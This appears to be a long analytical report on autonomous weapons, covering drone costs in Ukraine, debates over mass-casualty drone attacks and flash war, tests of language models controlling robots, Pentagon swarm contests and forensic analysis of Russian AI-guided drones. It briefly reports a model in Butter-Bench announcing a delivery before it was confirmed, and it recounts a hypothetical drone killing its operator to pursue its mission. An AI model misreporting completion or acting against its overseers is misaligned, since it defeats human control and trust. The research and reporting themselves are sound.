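A pilot flies a first-person-view (FPV) drone by watching video from its onboard camera. According to Novyny.LIVE's *110 миллиардов на дроны*, Ukraine's defence ministry set out in 2025 to buy 4.5 million FPV drones and to spend more than 110 billion hryvnias on drones. That comes to about 24,000 hryvnias (a little under $600) each, or less if some of the money went on other types. American drones cost far more. Forsal.pl's *Zbudują 7 mln dronów w rok. Ukraina rzuca wyzwanie Amerykanom* (2026) describes a $1.1 billion Pentagon programme to buy just under 200,000 similar drones by February 2027, which works out at about $5,500 each.

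| Assumptions | Drones launched | Cost per death | Cost of 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's figures | 200,000 | $400 | $40 million |
| Delivery multiplies the cost by 10 instead of 2 | 200,000 | $2,000 | $200 million |
| 10% success instead of 50% | 1 million | $2,000 | $200 million |
| Defences stop 90%, half of the rest kill | 2 million | $4,000 | $400 million |
| Defences stop 99%, half of the rest kill | 20 million | $40,000 | $4 billion |
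| Ukrainian price ($600) | 200,000 | $2,400 | $240 million |
| American price ($5,500) | 200,000 | $22,000 | $2.2 billion |
| Ukrainian price, defences stop 90%, half of the rest kill | 2 million | $24,000 | $2.4 billion |

The $100 price looks too low by a factor of six or more, although FPV drones are larger than the ones in the film and carry more explosive. Russell's guess was even lower. He told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that such weapons might cost as little as a landmine, about £6, which is far below anything on the current market.

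But a sixfold error in the price doesn't refute the argument, since many governments could afford $240 million. Interception matters more because it can raise the number of drones needed without limit. If defences improve from stopping 90% of the drones to stopping 99%, the attacker needs ten times as many. The 50% success rate is also a guess, and results in Ukraine vary widely with jamming, weather and the skill of the crew.

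### Delivering 200,000 drones

Ukraine now builds 200,000 small armed drones every week or two, though in 2020 it was reasonable to doubt that anyone would build that many. Charter97's *Украина задействует на передовой в два раза больше FPV-дронов, чем Россия* (2026), citing The Times, implies that Ukraine will produce about 4.5 million FPV drones this year. Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects 8 to 9 million, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). Building 200,000 drones takes 16 days at a rate of 4.5 million a year and about eight days at 9 million. The work is spread across more than 160 manufacturers, according to a count by Ukraine's security council reported in *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026).

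Getting all the drones to a city is harder. Aguirre suggests that enough drones for 100,000 deaths could fit in a 40-foot shipping container. Such a container holds about 67 cubic metres, so each of the 200,000 drones would have about a third of a litre of space, the volume of a drinks can. The drones in the film might just fit. If an FPV drone takes up 9 litres when packed, the same attack would need about 27 containers.

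A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised several objections, including the short range of cheap drones. He estimated that a $100 micro-drone could fly about 100 metres, and said that consumer drones with a range of 1 to 8 kilometres cost several hundred to several thousand dollars. A drone with a range of 100 metres can reach about 0.03 square kilometres around its launch point, so covering a city of 100 square kilometres would take more than 3,000 launch points. With a range of 5 kilometres, two or three would be enough. The war has weakened this objection, because a drone that flies several kilometres now costs about $600, but $100 is still too little to buy that range.

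The commenter also thought that people would have time to react, because drones flying at 20 kilometres an hour would need half an hour to spread out over 10 kilometres, and the first explosions would send everyone indoors, where most people already are. Aguirre replied that this was speculative and assumed that attackers would improve little while defenders protected every soft target. FPV drones are also several times faster than the commenter supposed. The commenter's point about buildings is stronger, since a drone that has to get through a wall or window needs more explosive or a second drone to clear the way.

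Autonomy would save the most labour if all the drones attacked at once. With crews of three to six people per drone, launching 200,000 piloted drones together would take 600,000 to 1.2 million people. If the drones needed no pilots but somebody still spent one minute unpacking, arming and setting out each one, the work would take about 3,300 hours, or a day for roughly 420 people. Containers that launched their drones automatically would need fewer people, but at present the "few people" would be closer to several hundred than to a lone attacker.

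Mass production has so far not removed the need for pilots. People still fly most of Ukraine's millions of FPV drones, and a crew can launch one after another all day. The war therefore shows that armed drones can be cheap and plentiful, but not what would happen if one person released 200,000 of them.

### Scharre's reply to the film

Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's autonomy directive and now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the film "very much science fiction" in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions that he attributes to it:

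- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- There are no effective defences against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

He considered these questionable at best. He argued that the United States was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and catch small drones, and that even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Drones with larger charges could blow holes in a wall, but a defender could add more layers.

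Both armies in Ukraine now hang nets over supply roads, which supports Scharre's point about chicken wire. But Ukraine's security council still attributes about 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones, even though the soldiers expect drones and often carry jammers. Drones that steer themselves would also get past radio jamming, one of the main defences Scharre lists. Nets, guns and interceptor drones would still work, but few cities have them.

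He was less right about production. Russell and his co-authors replied in 2018 that a small anti-personnel drone, the Switchblade, was already in mass production. The Switchblade is much larger than the drones in the film, with a wingspan of 0.6 metres, and an operator chooses its target. Since then, governments have bought millions of small lethal drones for use against armies, but nobody has publicly ordered them as weapons of mass destruction.

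### Who could launch such an attack

Scharre's doubts about terrorists have held up best. A group would have to make or steal the drones, move them without detection and coordinate the launch. Money alone doesn't provide those skills. Kallenborn gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had about a billion dollars, 25 times what Aguirre's attack would cost, but failed to make an effective biological weapon. One member fell into a vat of what the cult thought was botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest known poisons, and was unharmed.

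Aguirre accepts that no amateur will build a drone weapon of mass destruction. He is more worried about smaller states, which could buy such weapons from manufacturers and later lose some of them. Russell has the same concern, and compares the weapons with the tens of millions of Kalashnikov rifles in private hands. He notes that terrorists have no manufacturer to buy chemical and biological weapons from, whereas several companies already sell drones they advertise as autonomous.

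Russell proposes banning the physical weapon, because a factory that makes millions of drones is hard to hide. He told the Lords committee that the spread of the software is inevitable and that trying to contain it is probably futile. He added that a group converting a few civilian drones would gain nothing from autonomy, since human pilots do the job better at that scale.

A drone factory looks much the same whether its drones will be piloted or autonomous, so inspectors could not simply count drones. Russell suggests requiring a physical gap between the onboard computer and the firing circuit in piloted drones, so that nobody could make them autonomous with a software update. He also suggests checking that a country has roughly enough control stations for its piloted drones. These ideas came before Ukraine's production boom, and inspectors there would now have to check more than 160 companies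 in the middle of a war.

On LessWrong, the sceptics mostly doubted the proposed rules. One thought that having a person press "confirm" each time would change little if that person didn't understand the machine's choice. Another pointed out that universities and delivery companies were developing the same navigation software for peaceful uses, so a ban could only delay the weapons. Aguirre answered that what amateurs can build differs greatly from what major powers produce in an open arms race.

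### Cheaper wars

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues also worry about autonomous weapons, but for a different reason. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), they expect machines to replace soldiers in many battlefield roles. A government that loses robots instead of soldiers faces less political backlash for going to war, so it may start more wars, though they may be no easier to end.

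In slides for a talk on the paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that a country may turn to attacking civilians if its attacks on enemy robots fail to deter its rival. They think a ban would be ideal but won't get enough support, because countries tend to ban weapons that are both inhumane and not very effective, and autonomous weapons are neither inherently. They prefer limits on use, development and the degree of autonomy, with autonomous weapons supplementing human-operated ones. They also reject controls on chips and software, because autonomous weapons can run on small onboard processors and Russia has fielded many such weapons despite sanctions.

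The argument that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start doesn't depend on a $100 drone or an attack on a city, so it is harder to dismiss than the $400 estimate. But these weapons most clearly save soldiers' lives when only one side has them. Russell makes this point against people who say that autonomous weapons keep "our" soldiers safe, and it also limits the argument about easier wars. In Ukraine, where both sides use drones, Russia has still lost many soldiers. The temptation to start a war would be strongest for a rich country attacking a poorly armed one.

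The Effective Altruism Forum commenter doubted that more precise weapons make countries much more willing to fight, since he thought their willingness depends mainly on national interest. He also thought that incidents would be less likely to escalate if fewer people died in them. One case supports both sides, because the lack of a crew made Iran more willing to shoot down an American surveillance drone but also made the loss easier for the United States to accept. Iran shot down the drone in June 2019, and an Iranian commander said that his forces had spared a crewed aircraft nearby. President Trump then called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate.

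Aguirre weighs the soldiers' lives saved against the added risk of nuclear war. Suppose a war fought by people kills N soldiers and has a probability p of leading to a nuclear war that kills M people. The expected deaths are N + pM. If machines replace the soldiers but raise the probability to q, the expected deaths are qM. Using machines therefore leads to more expected deaths when q − p is greater than N ÷ M. (The essay gives a slightly different formula, which doesn't follow from these totals, but the conclusion is the same.) With 50,000 soldiers and 4 billion nuclear deaths, the break-even point is an increase of about 1 in 80,000 in the probability of nuclear war.

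On the other side, the commenter estimated that a 25% reduction in deaths from wars involving states, which were killing about 87,000 people a year, would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. He also suggested a 10% chance of nuclear war and 4 billion deaths as middle estimates. On those numbers, raising the chance of nuclear war from 10% to 10.02% would cancel out the lives saved, and he agreed that nuclear escalation mattered much more than the direct effects. But by the same arithmetic, if robots made escalation even slightly less likely, they would save far more lives than those of the soldiers they replaced. The result depends on whether autonomous weapons raise or lower the risk of nuclear war, and nobody has measured that.

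### Flash war

A separate argument concerns speed. On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to one another. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Scharre asks whether opposing weapons could cause a "flash war" in the same way, escalating faster than people can control. He takes this danger seriously although he dismissed *Slaughterbots*. The two positions are consistent because a flash war doesn't require cheap drones or attacks on civilians, and could begin between a few expensive ships.

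Mark Gubrud, a physicist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for decades, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* that nobody can test how two hostile sides' weapons will react to each other, because each side designs its systems in secret. Aguirre adds that commanders want their own weapons to be predictable, but an enemy can exploit a predictable weapon. Each side therefore has a reason to make its machines harder to predict.

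Whether an exchange of automatic attacks grows or dies out depends on the rules that people gave the machines, not on speed alone. Suppose each attack triggers an average of r automatic attacks in reply, and each round takes 10 seconds. If r is 0.9, one accidental shot leads to about 10 attacks in total and then the exchange stops. If r is 1.5, the thirtieth round, five minutes later, would contain about 190,000 attacks, provided the two sides had that many weapons ready. Faster machines would shorten each round, leaving people less time to intervene.

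Those rules would have to allow the machines to retaliate without approval. The autonomous guns on today's warships shoot down incoming missiles, which doesn't give the other side a new attack to respond to. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a more dangerous hypothetical scenario, in which leaders show toughness by programming fleets of tens of millions of drones to attack automatically if a red line is crossed. One violation triggers an attack that crosses another red line, and the exchange escalates into a global war.

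Software can order an attack in milliseconds, but physical distance slows the attack itself. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes half an hour to travel 50 kilometres, and its owner could recall it in that time if the radio link still worked. Missiles, and forces already close to each other, leave much less time. No one can halt two armies and reverse some of their attacks the way a stock exchange can halt trading and cancel some of the trades afterwards.

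There is little direct evidence. Jones cites a wargame by the research organisation RAND in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, but a wargame reflects how people expect machines to behave. Gubrud's concern began with a real disaster in 1988, when a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner. Under time pressure, the crew had relied too heavily on a complex automated system, but people made the decision to fire. He therefore doubts Scharre's suggestion that humans could be a fail-safe, since they would have to stay calm while their screens showed an attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) accepts that shorter decision times raise the risk of accidental escalation, but calls the effect on the chance of war between great powers "genuinely open".

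## Demonstrations of AI models operating robots, aircraft and weapons

A flash war would require machines that react within seconds, but a large language model can take several seconds to produce a single command. The models that best understand orders are therefore too slow to balance a robot or keep a drone level, so developers connect them to machines through faster programs. Companies, researchers and armed forces have tested parts of such systems on robot dogs, household robots, fighter aircraft and attack drones.

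### From an order to a motor

Suppose an officer tells a computer to search the road north of a bridge with two drones. The order passes through at least three programs before anything moves:

1. A language model turns the sentence into a plan, such as giving each drone half of the road, and writes the plan as commands that the drones' software accepts.
2. Navigation software turns each command into waypoints, which are coordinates along a route.
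3. A flight controller on each drone compares the drone's position and tilt with where they should be, and adjusts the motors many times a second.

Robots that handle objects have a similar structure. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) calls the planning model the orchestrator. An executor turns each of the orchestrator's instructions into gripper positions and joint angles. The executor is often a vision-language-action model, which produces movements directly from camera images and a written instruction.

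To train a model to control a robot, someone steers the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and the model learns from the recordings, as the designer of a test for humanoid robots explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Robots learned to insert a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras, although he had expected both tasks to require a sense of touch.

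Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes a command about every 12 milliseconds. The language models they tested produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would travel 70 to 140 metres between such commands. A flight controller can issue commands fast enough because it handles only a few sensor readings and motor speeds, while a large language model performs billions of calculations for every word it writes. Planning is less urgent because a route is usually still good if it arrives five seconds late.

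Drones of the kind used in Ukraine often combine a small image-recognition model on a cheap onboard computer with larger models in the cloud, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. Jamming then cuts the drone off from its planner in the cloud, but its flight controller keeps working.

### The same model with different controls

In work Anthropic published in July 2026, Berman and colleagues tested several language models, mostly in simulation, by giving them different kinds of control over the same robots. For tasks that needed fast reactions, they paused the simulator while the model generated its next command, so the results for direct control are better than a real robot would have achieved.

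| What the language model had to do | Best result |
|---|---|
| Direct each movement of a robot arm in a kitchen | Completed 5.5% of tasks |
| Write a program to drive a four-legged robot's joints | Kept the robot balanced for nearly two seconds |
| Make a humanoid robot stand up from the floor | No successes |
| Tell a four-legged robot with ready-made walking software where to go | 54 points out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks |
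| Supervise a vision-language-action model that moved the arm | Far better than moving the arm directly, but worse than the vision-language-action model alone |

In the last test, the language models sometimes overrode movements that would have worked. But on three new tasks that the vision-language-action model never completed by itself, the strongest language model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in a significant share of attempts. Using a language model as a planner seems most useful when the task is new to the vision-language-action model.

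Small additions to the controls also greatly improved performance. On ten of the kitchen tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it had a pointer it could move over the camera image to identify objects and measure distances.

Berman and colleagues conclude that testing a language model alone will understate what it can do with a competent controller. This matters for weapons because a military drone already has such a controller, so a model that cannot make a humanoid stand up may still be able to send a drone to a set of coordinates.

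### A robot dog and a beach ball

In August 2025 Anthropic randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave each team a robot dog. Only one team could use Claude. Each team had to make its robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's handheld controller, then through a program the team wrote, and finally with no human steering. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both completed. Neither robot fetched the ball without human steering.

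Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot's camera and laser scanner. The team without Claude believed incorrect information it found online, gave up on the easiest method and needed a hint from the organisers. Connecting code to an unfamiliar machine had been hard for people without training, and a language model made it much easier.

The experiment also nearly caused an accident. The team with Claude told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off. People had made the mistake, and the robot's software did not correct it.

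The experiment lasted one day and involved two small teams whose members all normally used Claude at work. Anthropic acknowledges that suddenly losing a familiar tool probably slowed the team without Claude, which would exaggerate Claude's advantage.

A follow-up in 2026 removed most of the human help. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, let Claude Opus 4.7 do the programming, while a researcher connected the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved commands. The total times for the four programming tasks that both human teams had finished were:

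- 361 minutes for the team without Claude
- 181 minutes for the team with Claude
- 9 minutes 35 seconds for Opus 4.7, averaged over three trials

Opus 4.1, the model the human team used in 2025, could not do these tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball but could not nudge the ball accurately enough to bring it back. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a working program, so the robot was capable of the task.

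The manufacturer's software controlled the robot's walking in both phases, so neither tested whether Claude could do that. Berman and colleagues used the same type of robot for some real-world trials, where the problems were mostly with vision and memory. Every model failed to guide the robot around a loop of office corridors. In one run, Opus 4.6 judged that a small bin directly ahead was out of the way, and the robot caught its leg in the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot towards the reflection of a table in a glass door, and people had to stop the robot.

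### Household errands

Anthropic was testing its own product in Project Fetch, although it published the failures too. *Butter-Bench* compared six models from five developers on the tasks involved in delivering butter in a home or office. It comes from Andon Labs, which tests AI models in practical jobs and has worked with Anthropic on AI-run vending machines.

The robot had wheels, a camera and a laser scanner but no arms. A language model could make it drive, turn, take a photograph or go to a point on a map, and could exchange messages with people. Ordinary navigation software controlled the motors. Each model attempted each of the six tasks five times. For comparison, three people operated the same robot through a web page, without knowing the building or the tasks in advance.

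The people completed 95% of the tasks on average. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%, and a version of Gemini that Google had trained specifically for robots completed 27%.

Two of the tasks resemble problems a weapon would face. In one, a person had left the place marked on the map, and the model had to notice and ask where they had gone. Every model failed every time, while the people who attempted the task always succeeded. A drone that flies to a truck's last known position also needs to detect that the truck has left.

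In the other task, the model had to wait for someone to confirm that they had taken the butter. The models succeeded in 10% of attempts and the people in 67%. In one run, Grok 4 announced the delivery and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later. This failure would be easier to prevent in a weapon, because engineers can build a lock that stays closed until a person approves, whatever the language model outputs.

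Sharrock and colleagues also saw a model drive the robot off the edge of some stairs while moving closer to photograph them as a warning. The model had correctly identified the stairs as a danger but could not control the robot precisely enough to avoid them.

These scores are for models from 2025. Newer models did clearly better in the navigation tests by Berman and colleagues, so current models would probably score higher. Thirty attempts per model in one building are also weak evidence of how often a model would fail outdoors with people trying to deceive it.

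### Fighter aircraft

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has tested software trained specifically to fly a fighter in close air combat, or dogfighting. A language model would not have time to write out a plan during a dogfight.

In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in 2020, a program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds of a simulated dogfight, according to Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*. The program won under the simulator's rules, so the result could not show how it would cope with a real aircraft, whose sensors and handling never exactly match a simulation.

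AI then flew a real aircraft, the X-62A (a modified F-16), in 12 tests at Edwards Air Force Base in December 2022, according to the base. A safety pilot was on board, and the opponents and weapons were simulated. A programme manager quoted by DARPA (2023) said the team had no major problems but saw some differences from the simulations.

In 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first test of its kind in the air. Earlier flight automation handled predictable situations with known rules, such as stopping a jet from hitting the ground, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), but a human opponent does not follow such rules.

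The pilots on board the X-62A never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights, according to Fox Business' *Air Force confirms first successful AI dogfight*. This is good evidence that the software could manoeuvre safely, at least in these tests, since the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other. But engineers were still adjusting the system heavily, changing more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Kaye's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight* notes that the Air Force did not say who won, so the results don't show whether the AI was better than a human pilot in a real aircraft.

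DARPA continued the combat demonstrations in 2024. That July, the Air Force chose five companies to write software for drone wingmen, uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters. It planned to have at least 1,000 of them by the late 2030s (Albon, 2024, *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen*). A drone wingman has no safety pilot on board, so a person would need a working radio link to take over.

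A widely reported Air Force drone test never took place. In May 2023 Tucker Hamilton, the service's chief of AI test and operations, seemed to describe a simulation in which a drone killed its operator for interfering with its mission. He later explained that this was a thought experiment, though he still called the outcome plausible, according to Undark.

### Language models directing attack drones

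In February 2026 Scout AI, a Californian defence company, published a video of an AI system called Fury coordinating an attack mission by a ground vehicle and several drones. The company's press release, Scout AI (2026), gives this sequence:

1. A commander enters the aim of the mission in ordinary language.
2. Fury writes a plan, and the commander approves it.
3. Fury gives each vehicle its tasks, in commands that the vehicle's existing software can read.
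4. One drone identifies the target vehicle, and Fury redirects the others.
5. After the attack, Fury assesses the damage.

The company left the flight controllers unchanged, so Fury works at a level above them, much as Claude did with the robot dog. It reads each vehicle's technical documentation and produces commands to match. If this works reliably, an army could add a language model to drones it already owns without redesigning them.

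Scout AI says that the demonstration used real vehicles and had no script or manual control. But the release omits how many attempts the company made, whether anyone jammed the radio links, and whether civilian vehicles or decoys were nearby. In a review of robot demonstrations, Epoch AI, a research group, warns that most show robots tuned to particular tasks and settings, and that their skills may not carry over to others. The same caution applies here, since a successful video shows that a system can work but not how often.

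The human role is also unclear. Scout AI says it kept an operator "in the loop for supervision", but supervision is usually called being "on the loop". The commander approved a plan before the drone identified the target vehicle. The system was semi-autonomous if the commander had already chosen that specific vehicle, but autonomous under the standard definition if the plan only described a type of vehicle and let the drones attack any match.

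A month earlier, in the Pentagon's first "Swarm Forge" test on January 8, a lead drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that the lead drone would identify what to hit. However, Auterion, which supplied the coordination software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI (*DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*, 2026). The video alone could make the weapons seem more autonomous than they were.

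The Pentagon then chose 25 companies, including Scout AI and Auterion, from 133 submissions for further Swarm Forge trials in Florida in June 2026. Some were to demonstrate their systems and others only to observe (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). Selection shows that the Pentagon was interested in a system, but it isn't a test result.

### The contest for voice-controlled swarms

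During Project Fetch, one member of the team using Claude controlled the robot dog with ordinary sentences as a side project, telling it, for example, to walk backwards or do push-ups. The Pentagon wants to control fleets of armed drones and boats the same way.

The Pentagon's contest for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator" began on January 13, 2026, with up to $100 million in prizes. The organisers are the Navy, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. According to the launch announcement (DIU, 2026), the contest has rounds of increasing difficulty, and a company that fails one is eliminated. The entrants include Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

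The aim is to let one person without special training command many vehicles of different types. If that worked, it would remove much of the need for pilots, but one person directing 50 drones would have much less time to check what each one was about to attack.

The orchestrator sits between the operator and the vehicles. In one of the winning bids for a place in the contest, three companies divided the work:

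- Applied Intuition supplied the operator's interface and some of the commands.
- Noda AI supplied the software that controls the drones as a group.
- Sierra Nevada Corporation integrated the parts.

An open-weight model from OpenAI would turn a commander's spoken words into digital instructions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026). People familiar with the plan said the model would have no role in operating the drone swarm, integrating weapons or authorising targets.

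For some orders, translation and decision-making are easy to separate. The Pentagon's example order for uncrewed boats, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", has only one reasonable meaning. Another sample order tells the vehicles to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", so some part of the system must determine what counts as a threat. If the language model translates "threat" into a list of vehicle types, it has helped to write a target profile, even though it appears only to be translating.

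Some defence officials share this concern. Several people told the Los Angeles Times that generative AI should be limited to translation and should not control how the drones behave. Language models can also produce false statements that look reliable, and a mistranslated order could send every drone in the group to the wrong place. Having the system read its plan back to the operator would catch some of these errors but would slow the process somewhat.

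The contest starts with software alone and uses real vehicles in later rounds. The final stages include sharing information about targets and running a mission from "launch to termination". The system must also work with an unreliable radio link, and might eventually have to run without the cloud. An open-weight model can do that because the military can install it on its own computers.

The guidance quoted by Breaking Defense also requires a display that accurately shows which vehicles are in contact, to prevent "false assumptions of control". Otherwise, an operator might order a drone to turn back and believe it was returning when it had never received the order.

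The contest was supposed to take six months. In November 2026 the Pentagon said the work had advanced. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reported that evaluators had tested the entries live, assessing how much they reduced operators' workload and how well they combined different vehicles. The Pentagon will publish the results only when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Ten months after the launch, the Pentagon had not said how often the systems misunderstood an order or what the drones did when that happened.

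## Evidence from recovered drones and battlefield records

Companies and armed forces choose which demonstrations to publish and usually leave out the failures. In a war, though, the enemy recovers some of their hardware and can examine it. Ukrainian investigators have taken apart Russian drones that crashed or failed to explode, and they say some carried software that could choose what to hit.

Wreckage can show what a drone was able to do, but not how often such drones succeed. Figures on success rates come mainly from interviews and official statements.

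### What investigators can learn from a wreck

A piloted drone needs either a radio with an antenna or a spool of optical fibre that unwinds behind it. If investigators find neither, they can be fairly sure that nobody was flying the drone when it hit. They then look for a computer that could have flown it instead, and try to read its files.

| Finding | What it supports | What else could explain it |
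|---|---|---|
| No antenna or modem | Nobody could steer the drone or call it off after launch | The drone was flying to stored coordinates, or the explosion destroyed the part |
| A camera and a small, powerful computer | The drone could run image-recognition software | The software only navigated, or only followed a target that a person had chosen |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drone found its way by comparing them with the ground below | Navigation of this kind has no bearing on who chose the target |
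| Code that lists types of target | The software could recognise those objects | It only adjusted the aim at a site that people had chosen |

None of these findings is enough by itself. Armies have long used drones that fly to stored coordinates without a pilot. The computer in the best-known cases, Nvidia's Jetson Orin, is a general-purpose product that students and start-ups use for robots and cameras. Ukrainian military intelligence has also reported finding one in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The target code is the most useful evidence, but investigators can read it only if it survives the crash and is not encrypted.

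Wreckage can also be evidence against claims of autonomy. The Russian company Kronshtadt promoted AI features for the Orion, a large surveillance and strike drone. Ukrainian specialists examined Orions that their forces had shot down and found no onboard computer of the kind such software usually needs. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) therefore classes the Orion as an ordinary piloted drone with some automated assistance.

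Video is harder to interpret. The manufacturer of the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, said it had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, and reports said the improved Lancet steered itself in the last phase of an attack. Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like human steering.

Recovered drones are also a biased sample. Drones that work properly blow up, so the intact ones are mostly failures. Ukraine encrypts the AI software on its drones to stop Russia from copying it, so outsiders know more about the code on some Russian drones than on Ukrainian ones. Most of the analysis of Russian wrecks comes from Ukrainian officials, who are not a neutral source.

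### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On July 6, 2026, about six small Russian drones flew into Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. They were Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing aircraft made of foam and plywood, and none was transmitting radio signals. Their operators had sent them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

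One drone hit the wall of an apartment building instead of reaching the station and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, died of their injuries.

The fullest account is a New York Times investigation by Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian air-defence commanders first suspected that software had guided the drones because the drones had Nvidia computers and cameras but no antennas, and further examination convinced them. Officials said the computer was unencrypted, so specialists could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code for the types of object it was trained to recognise and attack. They concluded that it was probably aiming for propane tanks at a station.

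The evidence for the hardware is strong. Officials showed reporters the remains of two unexploded drones, the reporters photographed the computer inside each, and Nvidia confirmed that the computers were Jetson Orins. Earlier coverage described a Molniya drone with only a camera and a computer, but the connection to Nvidia was still speculation then, according to TechRadar.

There is less evidence about the fatal drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the drone's wreckage does not appear in the Times article. Nvidia could identify its product but could not confirm what the code did, so the public depends on the Ukrainian officials' description of it. The officials also say that Russia had been testing such drones in the city in waves since May, targeting petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, and that they had found similar wrecks before July 6.

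The three people died because the drone failed to get round a building. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the software mistook a civilian for a soldier, which is a common fear about autonomous weapons. People had sent explosives to a petrol station in a city, and an accurate hit on a propane tank there could have killed even more civilians.

### Whether software chose the target

Kateryna Bondar told the Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. She described the Nvidia computer as the best proof that Russia was experimenting with such systems. Many headlines went further and called the drone fully autonomous.

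In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), weapons technology specialist Amy McAuliffe instead calls the same strike partially autonomous, because people picked the general target area and the software picked only the final strike point. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone to the Times as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

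The experts largely agree on what the drone did, but they differ on whether to call the petrol station or a propane tank the target. If the target was the station, people selected it and the software worked out where to hit it, as some missiles do when they aim for the weak point of a ship. If the target was the tank, the software selected it.

Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon could be judged by what it would have done if the station had had no propane tanks. If it would have flown off to look for tanks elsewhere, it fits the standard definition. The software played only a small role if the drone would have dived at the stored coordinates anyway. The answer might be in the code, but the officials have not described that part of it.

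McAuliffe's description is more exact, based on the facts made public so far. The Pentagon's directive allows the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon to select particular groups of targets, and the propane tanks at one named petrol station resemble such a group. The Red Cross definition fits her reading less well because the operators could not know which tank the drone would hit, although they knew the location to within the size of a forecourt.

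With the same camera, computer and code, the drone would clearly have been an autonomous weapon if its operators had given it a whole district to search instead of one petrol station. Regardless of how experts classify it, nobody could call the drone back after launch.

### The V2U, with and without a modem

There is stronger evidence of full autonomy in the V2U, another Russian drone, which carries up to three kilograms of explosive. Russia may have begun using it in February 2025. By mid-May, the Ukrainian radio expert Serhii Flash reported 30 to 50 flights a day on three parts of the front. That rate, at least 900 a month, was high for a weapon that seemed to be still being tested.

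On May 24, seven V2Us reportedly circled above the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived at cars and people in its market. One had coloured markings on its wings, which Flash thought the drones used to recognise each other by camera. If he is right, they could fly as a group without radio signals that Ukraine could jam.

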